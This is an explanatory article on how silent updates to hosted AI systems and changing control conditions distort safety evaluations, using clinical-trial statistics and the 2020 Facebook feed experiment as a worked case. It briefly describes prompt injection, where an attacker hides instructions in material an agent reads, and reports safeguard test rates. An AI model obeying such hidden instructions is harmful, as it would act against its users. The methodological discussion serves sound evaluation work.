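# Silent changes to the control condition: field experiments and safety evaluations of hosted AI models

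## Control conditions and hosted models

A control condition is the baseline against which an experiment compares a treatment. A drug trial, for example, compares patients who take a new pill with patients who take a placebo. Researchers can interpret the difference only if they know what the baseline was, and they may not know when somebody else runs the system they are studying. Facebook changed its news feed in 2020 while an experiment on that feed was running. Safety evaluators, who measure things like how often an AI model will help with a dangerous request, always face the possibility of such a change, because most of the leading models run on computers that the developers control, and the developers keep updating the models.

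### Treatment, control and the calendar

Many patients get better without treatment. Michael Posternak and Ivan Miller found in 2001 that depressed people on waiting lists improved by an average of 10 to 15% before anyone treated them, a result that the textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Research* cites as a warning. A clinic that measures its patients' depression, gives them a new therapy and measures again would be wrong to credit the therapy with the whole improvement, because some of it would have happened anyway. A control group, in this case similar patients who stay on the waiting list, shows how much would have happened without the therapy. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says that a control group has one major purpose, which is to separate outcomes caused by the treatment from outcomes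 with other causes, such as the natural course of the disease or the expectations of patients and observers.

The two groups have to be alike for this to work. If the therapists pick the patients who seem most motivated, the treated group will probably do better whether or not the therapy works. Random assignment avoids this by using a coin toss, or a computer equivalent, to decide which group each patient joins. Cochrane EPOC, which sets methods for reviews of health services research, explains in *What study designs should be included in an EPOC review* that if the groups are large enough, chance spreads all other influences evenly across them, including those nobody has measured.

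Control and treatment data also have to come from the same period. A concurrent control is baseline data that researchers collect over the same period as the treatment data. A non-concurrent control is baseline data from before that period. The difference often comes up in platform trials, which test several drugs against one shared control group and let drugs join or leave as the trial goes on. For a drug that joins in the third year, the control patients from the first two years are non-concurrent. Including them increases statistical power, but Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* that it can bias the estimate if outcomes have a trend over time.

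FDA's draft guidance *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026) gives an example of how such a trend arises. People who enter a trial at the start may have had the disease for years and have a poor outlook, while later entrants are more often newly diagnosed. If a drug added late in the trial is compared with those early control patients, it will look better than it is. The general term for a change over time in the measured outcome that the treatment did not cause is drift. FDA advises that the main comparison for a drug should generally use only control patients who could have received that drug when they enrolled.

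A before-and-after comparison has no such protection, because researchers measure, apply the treatment and measure again without running a baseline alongside the second measurement. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a founding text on research design, present it as a "bad example". The first weakness they list is "history", meaning whatever else happened between the two measurements. In a 1940 classroom study, France fell while students were reading Nazi propaganda, and the fall of France was a more likely cause of their changed attitudes than the reading. (The study had a better design than a bare before-and-after comparison, as Campbell and Stanley admit in a footnote.) They do accept the design for much work in physical laboratories, where an experimenter can isolate the apparatus from outside events. Cochrane EPOC, which deals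 with hospitals and clinics, where such isolation is impossible, strongly discourages reviewers from including uncontrolled before-and-after studies.

A result can lack internal validity or external validity. Suppose the depression clinic assigns 200 patients at random to the therapy or the waiting list, and the treated patients improve more. Internal validity concerns whether the therapy caused that difference among those patients in that clinic. External validity concerns whether the result also holds in other circumstances, such as in another town, with teenagers, or in the same clinic five years later. People tend to forget that a result may not hold at a later time, but *A narrative review of the application of the survey experiment* lists other times along with other situations and environments.

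Now suppose that halfway through the trial the clinic starts giving everyone on the waiting list a weekly phone call from a nurse and does not tell the researchers. Assignment is still random, and the gap between the groups still comes from what they received. But for the second half of the trial, the researchers are comparing therapy with phone calls while believing they are comparing it with no treatment. This changes the study's estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate.

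### What happens to a request

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on computers controlled by its developer or a hosting company, and that outsiders use over the internet. They reach it through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The user supplies a model name and some text, and receives an answer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the layers between the request and the answer.

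Suppose an evaluator asks for a convincing phishing email, to see whether the model will write one. The request identifies the model by a short name, such as "gpt-5.6". A router matches the name to a version of the model and forwards the request to a machine that runs it. The destination can depend on the user's region or account type, or on whether the developer is testing a new configuration on part of its traffic. The developer, or whoever built the application, then places a block of instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's words. These instructions may tell the model to decline anything that looks like fraud. Some systems also retrieve documents and add them to the text.

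All of this text then goes through the weights, the enormous set of numbers that training produced, which is what most people mean by "the model". The weights produce a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) rather than a whole sentence. Safety filters, often smaller models that classify text, can run before or after the weights. An input filter can stop a request for a phishing email before it reaches the weights, and an output filter can block the email after it has been generated.

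Sampling turns probabilities into words. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero, it always picks the most probable token. At higher settings, the same request can produce a refusal on one attempt and a finished email on the next, so evaluators repeat their requests and report rates. A common measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out.

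The hardware and software that run a model can also affect its output. Different chips and programs round numbers slightly differently, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen and, with it, the rest of the answer.

The served system is all of this together, meaning everything that shapes the answer. A model name fixes much less of it than users might suppose, and how much depends on the type of name. An alias is a name that the developer can point to a newer version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for its API, "gpt-5.6" is an alias for "gpt-5.6-sol". Another alias, "chat-latest", follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved it on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. An evaluator who sent requests to "chat-latest" from June through August would have combined answers from at least three versions under one name.

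A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights, usually with a date or version number in its name. Version pinning means requesting a named snapshot instead of an alias. A name's format doesn't reliably show which of the two it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot.

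A snapshot name reliably fixes only the model's weights. Anthropic commits to keeping them constant, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. OpenAI recorded such a change on 3 February 2026, when it reworked the software that serves GPT-5.2 and made the model about 40% faster without changing its weights.

Ristea and Mavroudis looked for such changes from the outside. Over two months in spring 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names and recorded the identifier that OpenAI attaches to a response to mark the configuration behind it. Even the most stable of the six, a dated snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different identifiers. The precise meaning of these identifiers is not public, so a new one is a sign that something in the system differed, but it does not show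 whether the answers did.

A developer can keep a model's weights fixed and still change other parts of the served system. A frozen snapshot, in the strict sense, is a whole served system that the developer keeps unchanged and available for a study. Without one, an evaluation may be affected by silent changes, which are changes to the served system that the developer does not tell its users about when they happen.

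### What evaluators compare

The comparison closest to a clinical trial tests one model with a safeguard and, as the control, without it. The secondary summary *Claude 4* reports Anthropic's test of its Claude Opus 4 model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The model scored 89% at preventing these attacks with safeguards and 71% without them. The 18-point gap measures the safeguards' effect only if everything else in the hosted system was the same in both conditions.

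Evaluators can meet that condition more easily than doctors can. A patient cannot both take a pill and not take it at the same moment, but an evaluator can send the same request to the guarded and unguarded models within seconds, in random order. The control is then concurrent, and an update to something both sides share, such as the weights, will reach both at about the same point in the test. But an evaluator can just as easily run all the unguarded tests in March and the guarded ones in May, after the safeguard is ready. That is a before-and-after comparison, and readers cannot distinguish it from a concurrent one by looking at the two percentages alone.

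Evaluators also test the same model name on two dates. The earlier measurement is the control, so the control is always non-concurrent. If evaluators only want to know whether the service behaves differently than it did on the first date, any change in the served system is part of the finding. If they want to attribute a difference to a particular cause, such as a new filter the developer announced between the tests, every other change in that period is drift. Replication has the same problem. Ristea and Mavroudis note that when a second team queries the same name and fails to reproduce a published result, it cannot tell whether the first team was wrong, the methods differed or the system had changed.

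Some of the problems that Campbell and Stanley describe in human subjects don't arise with models. A model with fixed weights does not get tired between tests or learn from having taken one before. History is still a problem, and so is what they call instrumentation, a change in the measuring device. Their example is a teacher whose grading standards shift between two batches of essays. Many evaluators now have a second AI model grade the answers, and if they reach that grader through an alias, it can change too. Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling the two batches of essays together and grading them without knowing which came first. This works equally well on saved model answers.

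The final comparison is between the tested version of a model and the released one. An outside auditor often gets access to a model before its release, and the public then relies on the auditor's findings when using the released product. The tested version serves as the baseline for the released version, which is the one people want to know about. Often, however, nobody tests the released version, and the auditor simply assumes that it matches the system that produced the results. The problem is therefore largely one of external validity, or whether a finding about one system at one time carries over to another. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a regulator cannot settle this from the model's name, because the name can stay the same while the system behind it changes.

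In all of these cases, the evaluator reports a result under a model's name and assumes that the name will keep referring to the same system. If the developer changes the served system partway through without telling anyone, which of the comparisons still measure what the evaluator intended?

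## The Facebook feed experiment of 2020

In the autumn of 2020, during the US presidential election, Facebook (now Meta) let a group of academics experiment on its news feed. The experiment had random assignment and a concurrent control, two protections that a simple before-and-after comparison lacks. But the company changed the control condition, and four years later researchers were arguing in the journal *Science* about what the results still meant.

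### The experiment

Facebook ranks the posts in a user's feed, favouring those most likely to keep the user on the site. Lawmakers had for years blamed this ranking for dividing Americans. One proposed remedy was a chronological feed, which puts the newest post first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested that remedy on Facebook and Instagram in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*.

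Meta recruited the participants in August 2020 through survey invitations at the top of their feeds, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). They were adults living in the United States who agreed to take five surveys and share their activity on the platform. In a sister experiment on reshared posts, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation consented. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another sister experiment, which ran on the same dates with 23,377 Facebook users.

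From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group the chronological feed and left the control group with the ranked one. The volunteers were heavy users. The control group spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average US user, and the chronological group spent 37% more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a release from CSMaP, a New York University centre that one of the project's leaders co-directs. The researchers weighted the sample by traits such as predicted ideology and number of friends so that the estimates would describe users in general.

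On Facebook, the chronological feed cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Critics of the study usually say instead that this share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. The two figures describe the same gap, because for every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, a ranked feed of equal length had about 59, and going from 59 to 100 is an increase of about 69%. The chronological feed also contained somewhat less content from politically like-minded sources (48.1%, against 53.7% in the ranked feed) and from the other side (18.7% against 20.7%).

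None of this had a detectable effect on how far apart people stood on issues, how much they disliked the other party, what they knew about politics or whether they said they had voted. Guess and colleagues gave several reasons for caution, including that three months may be too short and that the United States may not resemble other countries. They also noted that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked, so the ranking could affect them indirectly.

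### The emergency measures

Two days before the experiment began, the Facebook executive Nick Clegg told *USA Today* that the company had contingency plans for the election but would not discuss them. The plans consisted of 63 measures, which the company called "break the glass" measures. Much of what the public knows about them comes from a leaked memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Jackson (2024), who co-wrote the memo, notes in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that the memo describes only 12 of the 63. The committee obtained the full list, with dates, but never published it.

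Several of the 12 measures worked by demotion, or showing a post to fewer people without deleting it. Under "proportional demotion", if Facebook's software classified a post as hate speech with 80% confidence, the company cut the post's distribution by 80%. Other measures demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, or news pages with a low score for "news ecosystem quality", Facebook's internal rating of publishers. Others applied to groups; for instance, Facebook stopped recommending any group less than 21 days old because new groups were hard for its software to classify.

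González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, compiled a timeline from the memo, press reports and a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They belong to the same project as Guess and colleagues, and many of the same people wrote both papers. The timeline puts the first measure on 4 October, though people often date the measures to the days after the election. The table shows the timeline alongside the dates of the experiment, with survey dates taken from the sister experiment on like-minded sources.

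| Date in 2020 | Experiment | Emergency measures on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Treatment starts | First dated measure is ten days away |
| 4 to 26 October | Third survey, 9 to 23 October | Facebook launches measures on eight separate dates |
| 3 to 5 November | Election on the 3rd, fourth survey starts on the 4th | Facebook launches several more on the 5th |
| Late November to mid-December | Fifth survey starts on 9 December | Facebook withdraws many of the measures |
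| 23 December | Treatment ends | Many remain out of force until after 6 January |

The control group's feed therefore changed over the three months. Facebook altered the ranking in steps, kept it unusually restricted for some weeks and then partly restored it. In the sister experiment, the researchers took all their attitude measurements from the last two surveys, which people answered either around the time of Facebook's November measures or while Facebook was withdrawing them.

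Demotion lowers a post's place in a ranking, and a chronological feed has no ranking. Measures of that kind would have changed what the control group saw and largely missed the treatment group, so a platform-wide change could widen or narrow the gap between the two. Other measures must have affected both groups. If Facebook froze the comments under a post, they were frozen for everyone. Demotion could also have affected the treatment group indirectly. If it stopped a false story from spreading among people with ranked feeds, their friends with chronological feeds were less likely to receive it. The public record does not show how much of the change affected only one group.

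The academics knew, or could have known, that emergency measures existed, since Clegg had mentioned them in September and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on them in October. González-Bailón and colleagues write in their supplement that the academic team asked Meta for more information about the measures and did not receive it. Meta's reason was that publicity might help adversaries and make the measures less effective in future. But Meta has also said that it was transparent with researchers about what it did during the study. Both accounts could be true if Meta told the team that measures were in force but not which ones or when, though neither side has published enough to check this.

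The project had safeguards against interference by Meta, but none of them limited what the company could do to the news feed, which was the control condition, while the study was running. The academics controlled the analysis, filed their plans for it before the data came in, took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) firmly reject a later claim that the project let its industry partner control how variables were coded, though they agree that companies have too much power over access to data.

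### The 24% figure

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter published in *Science* in September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported the 63 changes. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's ranking reduces misinformation in ordinary times, although the study had measured its effect during an emergency.

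To see whether the changes mattered, they used the Facebook URLs dataset, which Meta had made available to outside researchers and which records how many times users viewed links. They sorted more than a thousand news sources into trustworthy and untrustworthy, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and tracked views of each group over about a year. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy sources' share of news views was down by around 24%. They concluded that a "considerable portion" of the 40.9% difference may therefore be due to the temporary changes.

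This is a before-and-after comparison, with the weakness that Campbell and Stanley called history. The dividing line is election day, and what people wanted to read and what publishers wrote both changed that week, regardless of what Facebook was doing to the feed. Using a share of news views instead of a raw count removes any general rise or fall in news reading, but not a change that affected trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets differently. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation may have enlarged their figure. A surge before the vote would have raised the starting point and made the later fall look steeper, while a surge after the vote would have partly hidden the effect of the measures.

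The dates match the known measures only loosely. The period of lower views is counted from 3 November, which puts all of October in the "before" period, although Facebook had launched measures on at least eight days by then. The period of lower views continues into March and includes the weeks in December when many of the measures were not in force. Only 51 of its 126 days fall within the experiment.

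The two studies also measure different things. Bagchi and colleagues looked at links to news sites that users had shared at least 100 times, and calculated what share of news views went to untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues looked at everything in a participant's feed, including posts that weren't news, and counted a source as untrustworthy if it had at least two reports against it. Bagchi and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their ratings with those of another service, NewsGuard, so the choice of rater may not matter much. But it certainly matters whether raters judge sources or individual posts. In the data of González-Bailón and colleagues, fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 widely shared posts false, and only about 16,000 of those also carried the "untrustworthy" label.

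For these reasons, subtracting 24 from 40.9 doesn't give the normal effect of ranking. The 24 is a change over time among Facebook users at large, while the 40.9 is a gap between two groups over the same three months. Bagchi and colleagues don't do the subtraction, and they name the differences in measure and period. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), is less careful with the number. He writes in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that a re-analysis estimates the measures "cut" the untrustworthy share by around 24%. That is a causal claim, whereas Bagchi and colleagues say only that the fall is likely due to changes in the feed.

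Other evidence on whether the measures worked is mixed. González-Bailón and colleagues tracked every post that US adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. The number of widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false fell by about 90% from 1 July to 1 December, compared with about 30% for all widely shared posts. The number rated false was already close to zero just before election day. Such a large drop during a fierce campaign is hard to attribute to lost interest in politics, and the team suspects that Facebook's interventions caused it. But this too is a comparison across time, and much of the decline came before most of the measures on the timeline. The team takes the early decline as a sign that Facebook made important changes that nobody has documented.

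The same paper offers some support to defenders of the original study. The team reported that, as far as it could tell, Facebook's policies on ranking the feed did not change significantly during the election period, and the emergency measures were decisions about content moderation. This support may be weak, because the team had asked Meta for details and not received them, and because several measures on its own timeline demote posts, which changes what a ranked feed shows whether it is called moderation or ranking.

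A third team, Bandy and Diakopoulos, studied the browsing of 1.3 million desktop users around the November change to the news-quality rating. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) summarises their results as a fall in daily visits to low-quality publishers, with traffic hardly changing from month to month. Bagchi and colleagues consider this consistent with their own result, because they counted average views per news item while Bandy and Diakopoulos counted total visits. They may be right, but this also shows how much the size of the effect depends on what is counted.

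The 24% figure suggests that the control condition probably changed enough to matter, but it is a very weak estimate of the study's error. It would not reverse the finding, because even if the entire fall had affected only the ranked feed, for all three months, that feed would still have had less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. To cancel the difference, the measures would have had to cut the ranked feed's share by 40.9%, by the definition Guess and colleagues used. Nobody has published the data that would rule out a cut that large.

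### Validity or generalisation

Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results, and point out that they had cautioned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their original paper did warn that the results might have been different if the comparison had used another ranking system.

The criticism leaves the experiment's internal validity intact. The experiment assigned users to feeds at random, and both groups went through the same election on the same days, so the measured differences came from the feeds. Bagchi and colleagues write that the change "affects the validity and conclusion of their study". The claim about validity goes too far, unless validity includes whether the control condition was what readers thought it was.

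The warning in the original paper was not enough, and the letter has the stronger argument here. The warning helps readers who want to apply the result to another ranking system, but not those who consider only the United States in the autumn of 2020 and wrongly assume that the control group had Facebook's normal feed. The control condition changed during the study, as it would in a clinic whose waiting-list patients started getting phone calls from a nurse. Although many people wanted to know how a chronological feed compares with Facebook's usual algorithm, the study compared it with the feed that Facebook ran during an emergency, averaged over the weeks before, during and after the strictest measures.

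Even a specialist can miss the difference. The political scientist Kevin Munger is known for his work on temporal validity (external validity across time), and Bagchi and colleagues cite his 2019 article on this weakness in online field experiments. In *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, a post he wrote when the Facebook results came out in 2023, Munger complained that 32 months had passed since the experiment and that TikTok had transformed social media in the meantime. He added that the algorithm is never static. Yet in the same post he wrote, in the present tense, that "the Algorithm" results in less political content and less clickbait from sources with no credibility. He had not had time to read the papers closely, but he would not have learned about the 63 changes from a closer reading.

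*Science* published the letter alongside *Context matters in social media*, an editorial by two of its editors (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Holden Thorp, the editor in chief, said that the paper did not need a correction but that readers should know of the concerns, particularly with another election weeks away (*Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Slashdot's excerpt from a *Wall Street Journal* report). That seems fair, since the numbers in the paper were accurate but its description of the control condition was incomplete.

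The finding on attitudes is harder to judge, because the URLs dataset has no information on what anyone believed. The measures may have made the ranked feed less polarising than usual, hiding some of the polarisation it normally causes. A later experiment from the same project tests part of this. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) reduced participants' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% during the same election. They found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among those who had seen the most content from these sources. Since a 70% cut had no detectable effect, the 24% cut in the control group's feed probably did not hide much.

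This reassurance has limits. As Rizoiu points out, the emergency measures also applied to the control group's feed in the newer experiment, so that group was not on everyday Facebook either. The treatment also removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day. Besides untrustworthy sources, the emergency measures targeted hate speech and calls for violence, which could plausibly matter more for how people feel about the other party. No published experiment isolates the effect of those measures.

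Nobody can now settle the question by rerunning the original study. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news posts on Facebook fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to posts by shops, sports leagues and other non-news pages rose. The fall is much larger than anything they found for 2020, and they attribute it to changes in the algorithm. In April 2025 Meta also ended its US fact-checking programme, which had supplied the verdicts the project used to decide which sources were untrustworthy.

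## What a changing control does to an estimate

The Facebook experiment produced one set of results, although its control condition changed several times. Simple arithmetic shows what such results mean and why a before-and-after comparison would have been worse.

In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know how far an output filter lowers the rate at which a hosted model complies with harmful requests. The rate is 20% without the filter and 13% with it. Then the developer silently updates the weights. The new version refuses more harmful requests by itself, so the rate falls to 14% without the filter and 12% with it.

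| | Without the filter | With the filter | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 13% | −7 points |
| New version | 14% | 12% | −2 points |
| Change at the update | −6 points | −1 point | |

The filter has a smaller effect on the new version because there is less for it to catch. We assume for now that these percentages are the true rates, which an evaluator would find with an unlimited number of requests.

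### Testing through the update

Suppose the evaluator sends 1,000 requests to the model with the filter and 1,000 to the model without it, in random order, and the update arrives partway through. Let w be the share of requests sent before the update. Because the order is random, w is about the same in both conditions, and the measured rates (in %) are:

- without the filter: w × 20 + (1 − w) × 14
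- with the filter: w × 13 + (1 − w) × 12

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the estimated effect:

w × (−7) + (1 − w) × (−2)

The estimate is an average of the effects before and after the change, weighted by the share of testing done on each version. This holds for any four rates. The 6-point fall in the baseline does not appear as a separate term, because each version's filtered rate is compared only with the same version's unfiltered rate.

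If the update comes exactly halfway, the estimate is −4.5 points. This is statistically unbiased, because if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times, with the update always at the midpoint, the results would centre on −4.5, the filter's average effect over the test period. But the filter didn't lower the rate by 4.5 points on either version of the model. It now lowers the rate by 2 points, so someone using the estimate to decide whether to keep the filter would think it more than twice as useful as it is.

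The weights also depend on when the update happens to arrive. If it arrives after 800 of the 1,000 requests in each condition, the estimate is −6, and if it arrives after 100, the estimate is −2.5. The new version's weight depends only on the share of testing done after its release, even if it stays in service for a year.

An evaluator who knows the date of the update can split the data there and report two effects, but this takes a lot of data. With 1,000 independent requests in each condition, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 1.6 points for the pooled estimate. After a split at the midpoint, it is more than 2 points for each version's effect and about 3.2 points for the difference between the two effects. The true difference is 5 points, so even an evaluator who knew the date could not be confident that the filter's effect had changed. An evaluator who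 does not know about the update has no reason to split the data.

This all depends on w being the same in both conditions. Suppose the evaluator sends 80% of the unfiltered requests before the update but only 20% of the filtered ones. The measured rates are then 18.8% and 12.2%, and the estimate is −6.6, even though the requests in total are split evenly between the versions. If the evaluator sends every unfiltered request before the update and every filtered one after it, the estimate is −8, a larger reduction than the filter produces on either version. Platform trials can run into this problem when drugs join or leave and the chance of getting the control treatment changes. The FDA advises researchers to allow for it, either by analysing each period separately or by weighting patients according to their chances of each assignment.

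### Testing on either side of the update

That extreme case is the before-and-after comparison. The evaluator measures 20% without the filter in March, switches the filter on and measures 12% in May. To see what the −8 consists of, add and subtract the rate that nobody measured, the new version's rate without the filter:

(12 − 14) + (14 − 20) = −2 − 6 = −8

The first bracket is the filter's effect on the new version, and the second is drift. A before-and-after estimate always equals effect plus drift, and the evaluator cannot separate them without the missing 14. If that number had been 20, the filter would have caused the whole 8-point drop. If it had been 12, the filter would have done nothing, and if it had been 9, the filter would have made the model worse. The evaluator would have measured 20% and 12% in every case. Sending ten times as many requests would make the estimate of −8 more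 precise but would not show how much of it was drift.

The −8 also splits in a second way, through the other rate that nobody measured, the old version's rate with the filter:

(13 − 20) + (12 − 13) = −7 − 1 = −8

Here the effect is the filter's effect on the old version, and the drift is the change in the filtered model. Both splits are correct. The first measures what the filter adds to the current model, and the second measures what it did for the model it was built for. They differ because the update and the filter stop many of the same answers. The filter alone removes 7 points from the old rate and the update alone removes 6, but together they remove only 8 instead of 13. The 5-point difference is overlap, and no calculation can determine whether the filter or the update removed it.

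If the update had changed the filtered and unfiltered rates by the same amount, there would be no overlap and the two splits would agree. Researchers often assume that the changes are equal, and several of the corrections below depend on that assumption.

Drift can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. If the update had made the model more compliant, so that the new version had a rate of 27% without the filter and 20% with it, the filter would be lowering the rate by 7 points. But the evaluator would measure 20% both before and after adding the filter, and conclude that the filter was useless.

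### Pooling old and new controls

A platform trial that pools its concurrent and non-concurrent controls falls between these two cases. In *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials*, Lee and Wason (2020) simulated how this pooling affects the results.

In their model, a patient's outcome is the sum of the treatment's average result, a time trend and random noise. The trend depends only on when the patient enrolled, so it is the same for every treatment. It either rises steadily from zero to λ (lambda) over the trial or, more like a software update, jumps by λ when the new drug joins.

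The simulated trial starts with one drug and a control. Each gets 550 patients in total, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual outcomes vary), with a 5% risk of a false positive. A second drug joins after a quarter, half or three-quarters of the control patients have enrolled. It gets 550 patients, 1,100, or as many as the control group still has to recruit. Lee and Wason tried values of λ from 0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations and simulated each combination 100,000 times.

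The bias from pooling all the controls takes only a few lines to derive. Let s be the share of control patients who enrolled before the step. Everyone on the new drug enrolled after it, so their average outcome includes the whole of λ. Only a share 1 − s of the control patients did, so the control average includes (1 − s) × λ. Subtracting one from the other gives:

true effect + λ − (1 − s) × λ = true effect + s × λ

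The bias is the size of the step multiplied by the share of controls recruited before it. With a step of 0.08 and three-quarters of the controls recruited before it, the bias is 0.06, which matches the largest bias in the simulations and is 40% of the effect the trial was designed to detect. A steady rise to the same level produces half the bias, because the average outcomes of early and late patients differ by only half the total rise.

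The formula also applies to the filter. Suppose the evaluator already has 1,000 unfiltered results from the old version, then runs 1,000 unfiltered and 1,000 filtered requests on the new one. The pooled control rate is 17% and the filtered rate is 12%, so the estimate is −5 points, but the true effect on the new version is −2. The bias of −3 is half of the 6-point drop because half the controls are old. In a before-and-after comparison, all the controls are old, so s is 1 and the bias is the full −6. Pooling lowers the standard error from about 1.5 points to 1.3 but adds 3 points of bias.

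Bias of this kind also changes how often a trial reaches the wrong verdict. Lee and Wason found that with an upward trend and pooled controls, useless drugs passed the test more often than the intended 5%. The problem was worst when the step was large and the drug joined late. It also grew when more patients received the new drug, since extra patients reduce the noise and leave the bias as it was. For the largest step, the latest entry and 1,100 patients on the new drug, their test formula implies a false-positive rate of about 31%. A downward trend has the opposite effect, with fewer false positives and more good drugs missed. (In the filter example lower is better, so a downward step flatters the filter.)

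Lee and Wason concluded that, at least in a trial of this size, pooling keeps the error rates near their intended values only if the trend is very small, below about 0.5% of a standard deviation. For a harmful-compliance rate of 20%, the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no result is 40 percentage points, so the limit would be 0.2 points. The invented update moved the baseline by 6 points, or 15% of a standard deviation, which is nearly twice the largest step they simulated.

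In the simulations, the first drug's group recruited patients alongside the control group from the start, and its bias, false-positive rate and power (the chance of detecting a real effect) stayed the same whatever the trend. Concurrent controls gave this protection, but it may be less complete in practice. Lee and Wason's trend adds the same amount to every group, so the drug's effect never changes. They did not simulate a case like the filter's, where the effect itself shrinks from 7 points to 2.

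### Correcting for the step

Researchers can keep the old controls and try to correct for the change in the analysis. One of two corrections that Lee and Wason tested assumes that outcomes rise or fall in a straight line as patients enrol. It works when the trend is a straight line, but it left a bias of up to 0.038 when the trend was a step of 0.08. They point out that nobody can know the shape of a trend when planning a trial.

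The other correction allows for a step when the new drug joins. It removes the bias completely but makes the old controls almost irrelevant. In the filter example, this analysis estimates a starting level for the unfiltered model, a change at the update and an effect of the filter. The old unfiltered results set the starting level at 20%. The new unfiltered results came in at 14%, so the estimated change is −6 percentage points. The predicted rate for the new version without the filter is therefore 20 − 6 = 14%, and the filter's effect is 12 − 14 = −2 percentage points. Any other old rate would have produced the same effect, because the estimated change would have shifted to compensate, so adjusting for a step amounts to using only concurrent controls.

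The old controls can add some information if another treatment ran in both periods, because that treatment's results also help to estimate the step. In Lee and Wason's trial the first drug ran in both periods, but they found that the early controls still added very little. Bofill Roig and colleagues explain that using the data this way assumes the time trend is the same in every group, on whatever scale the analysis uses.

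A model update can easily break that assumption. Suppose the evaluator has tested the unfiltered model and the first filter on both versions, with equal numbers of requests, and now tries a second filter on the new version only. The rate with the second filter is 10%, so its true effect is 10 − 14 = −4 points. An analysis that assumes the update changed every condition's rate by the same amount averages the unfiltered model's change of −6 points and the first filter's change of −1, and gets −3.5. It then estimates the new version's unfiltered rate as 15.25% instead of 14%, and the second filter's effect as −5.25 points. Measuring effects as percentage reductions instead of points doesn't help, because the first filter removed 35% of harmful answers on the old version and only 14% on the new one.

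### Should trials use old controls at all?

Statisticians keep returning to non-concurrent controls because recruiting concurrent ones is expensive and slow. Each concurrent control patient also goes without the new drug, and for a rare disease there may not be enough patients to fill a second control group. Lee and Wason found that when the trend was small, pooling both kinds of control improved precision enough to outweigh the bias, so the pooled estimate was closer to the truth on average. They recommend planning confirmatory trials as if only concurrent controls will count, then comparing the results with and without the non-concurrent ones.

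Kert Viele, a statistician at the consultancy Berry Consultants, argues for using older data in *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols* (Viele, 2026), a commentary on the FDA's latest draft. He says the early controls in a platform trial are much better than ordinary historical data, since they come from the same protocol, often the same hospitals and sometimes only a few months earlier. He describes two ways to use them. Borrowing them as historical data requires the outcome itself to be stable, so that, for example, untreated patients die at the same rate in both periods. Modelling change over time allows the death rate to change as long as the difference between treatments stays the same. Viele prefers the second because it assumes less, and because people already speak of "the" treatment effect in most trials as if it were constant.

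Neither assumption holds in the filter example. The unfiltered rate fell from 20% to 14%, and the filter's effect shrank from 7 points to 2. Viele's argument is persuasive for a trial whose staff control the protocol and record what changes, but evaluators of hosted models often have no such record.

Bofill Roig and colleagues reviewed 43 papers on statistical methods for using non-concurrent or other outside controls. Most of the methods give older data less weight, often according to how closely it resembles the newer data. The simplest, called test-then-pool, checks whether the old and new controls differ significantly and combines them if they don't. But a small study can miss a large difference. With 100 unfiltered requests on each version, a standard test would detect the 6-point drop only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the evaluator would pool the data and get a biased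 estimate. None of the methods that give old data less weight keeps the false-positive rate at its intended level in every situation.

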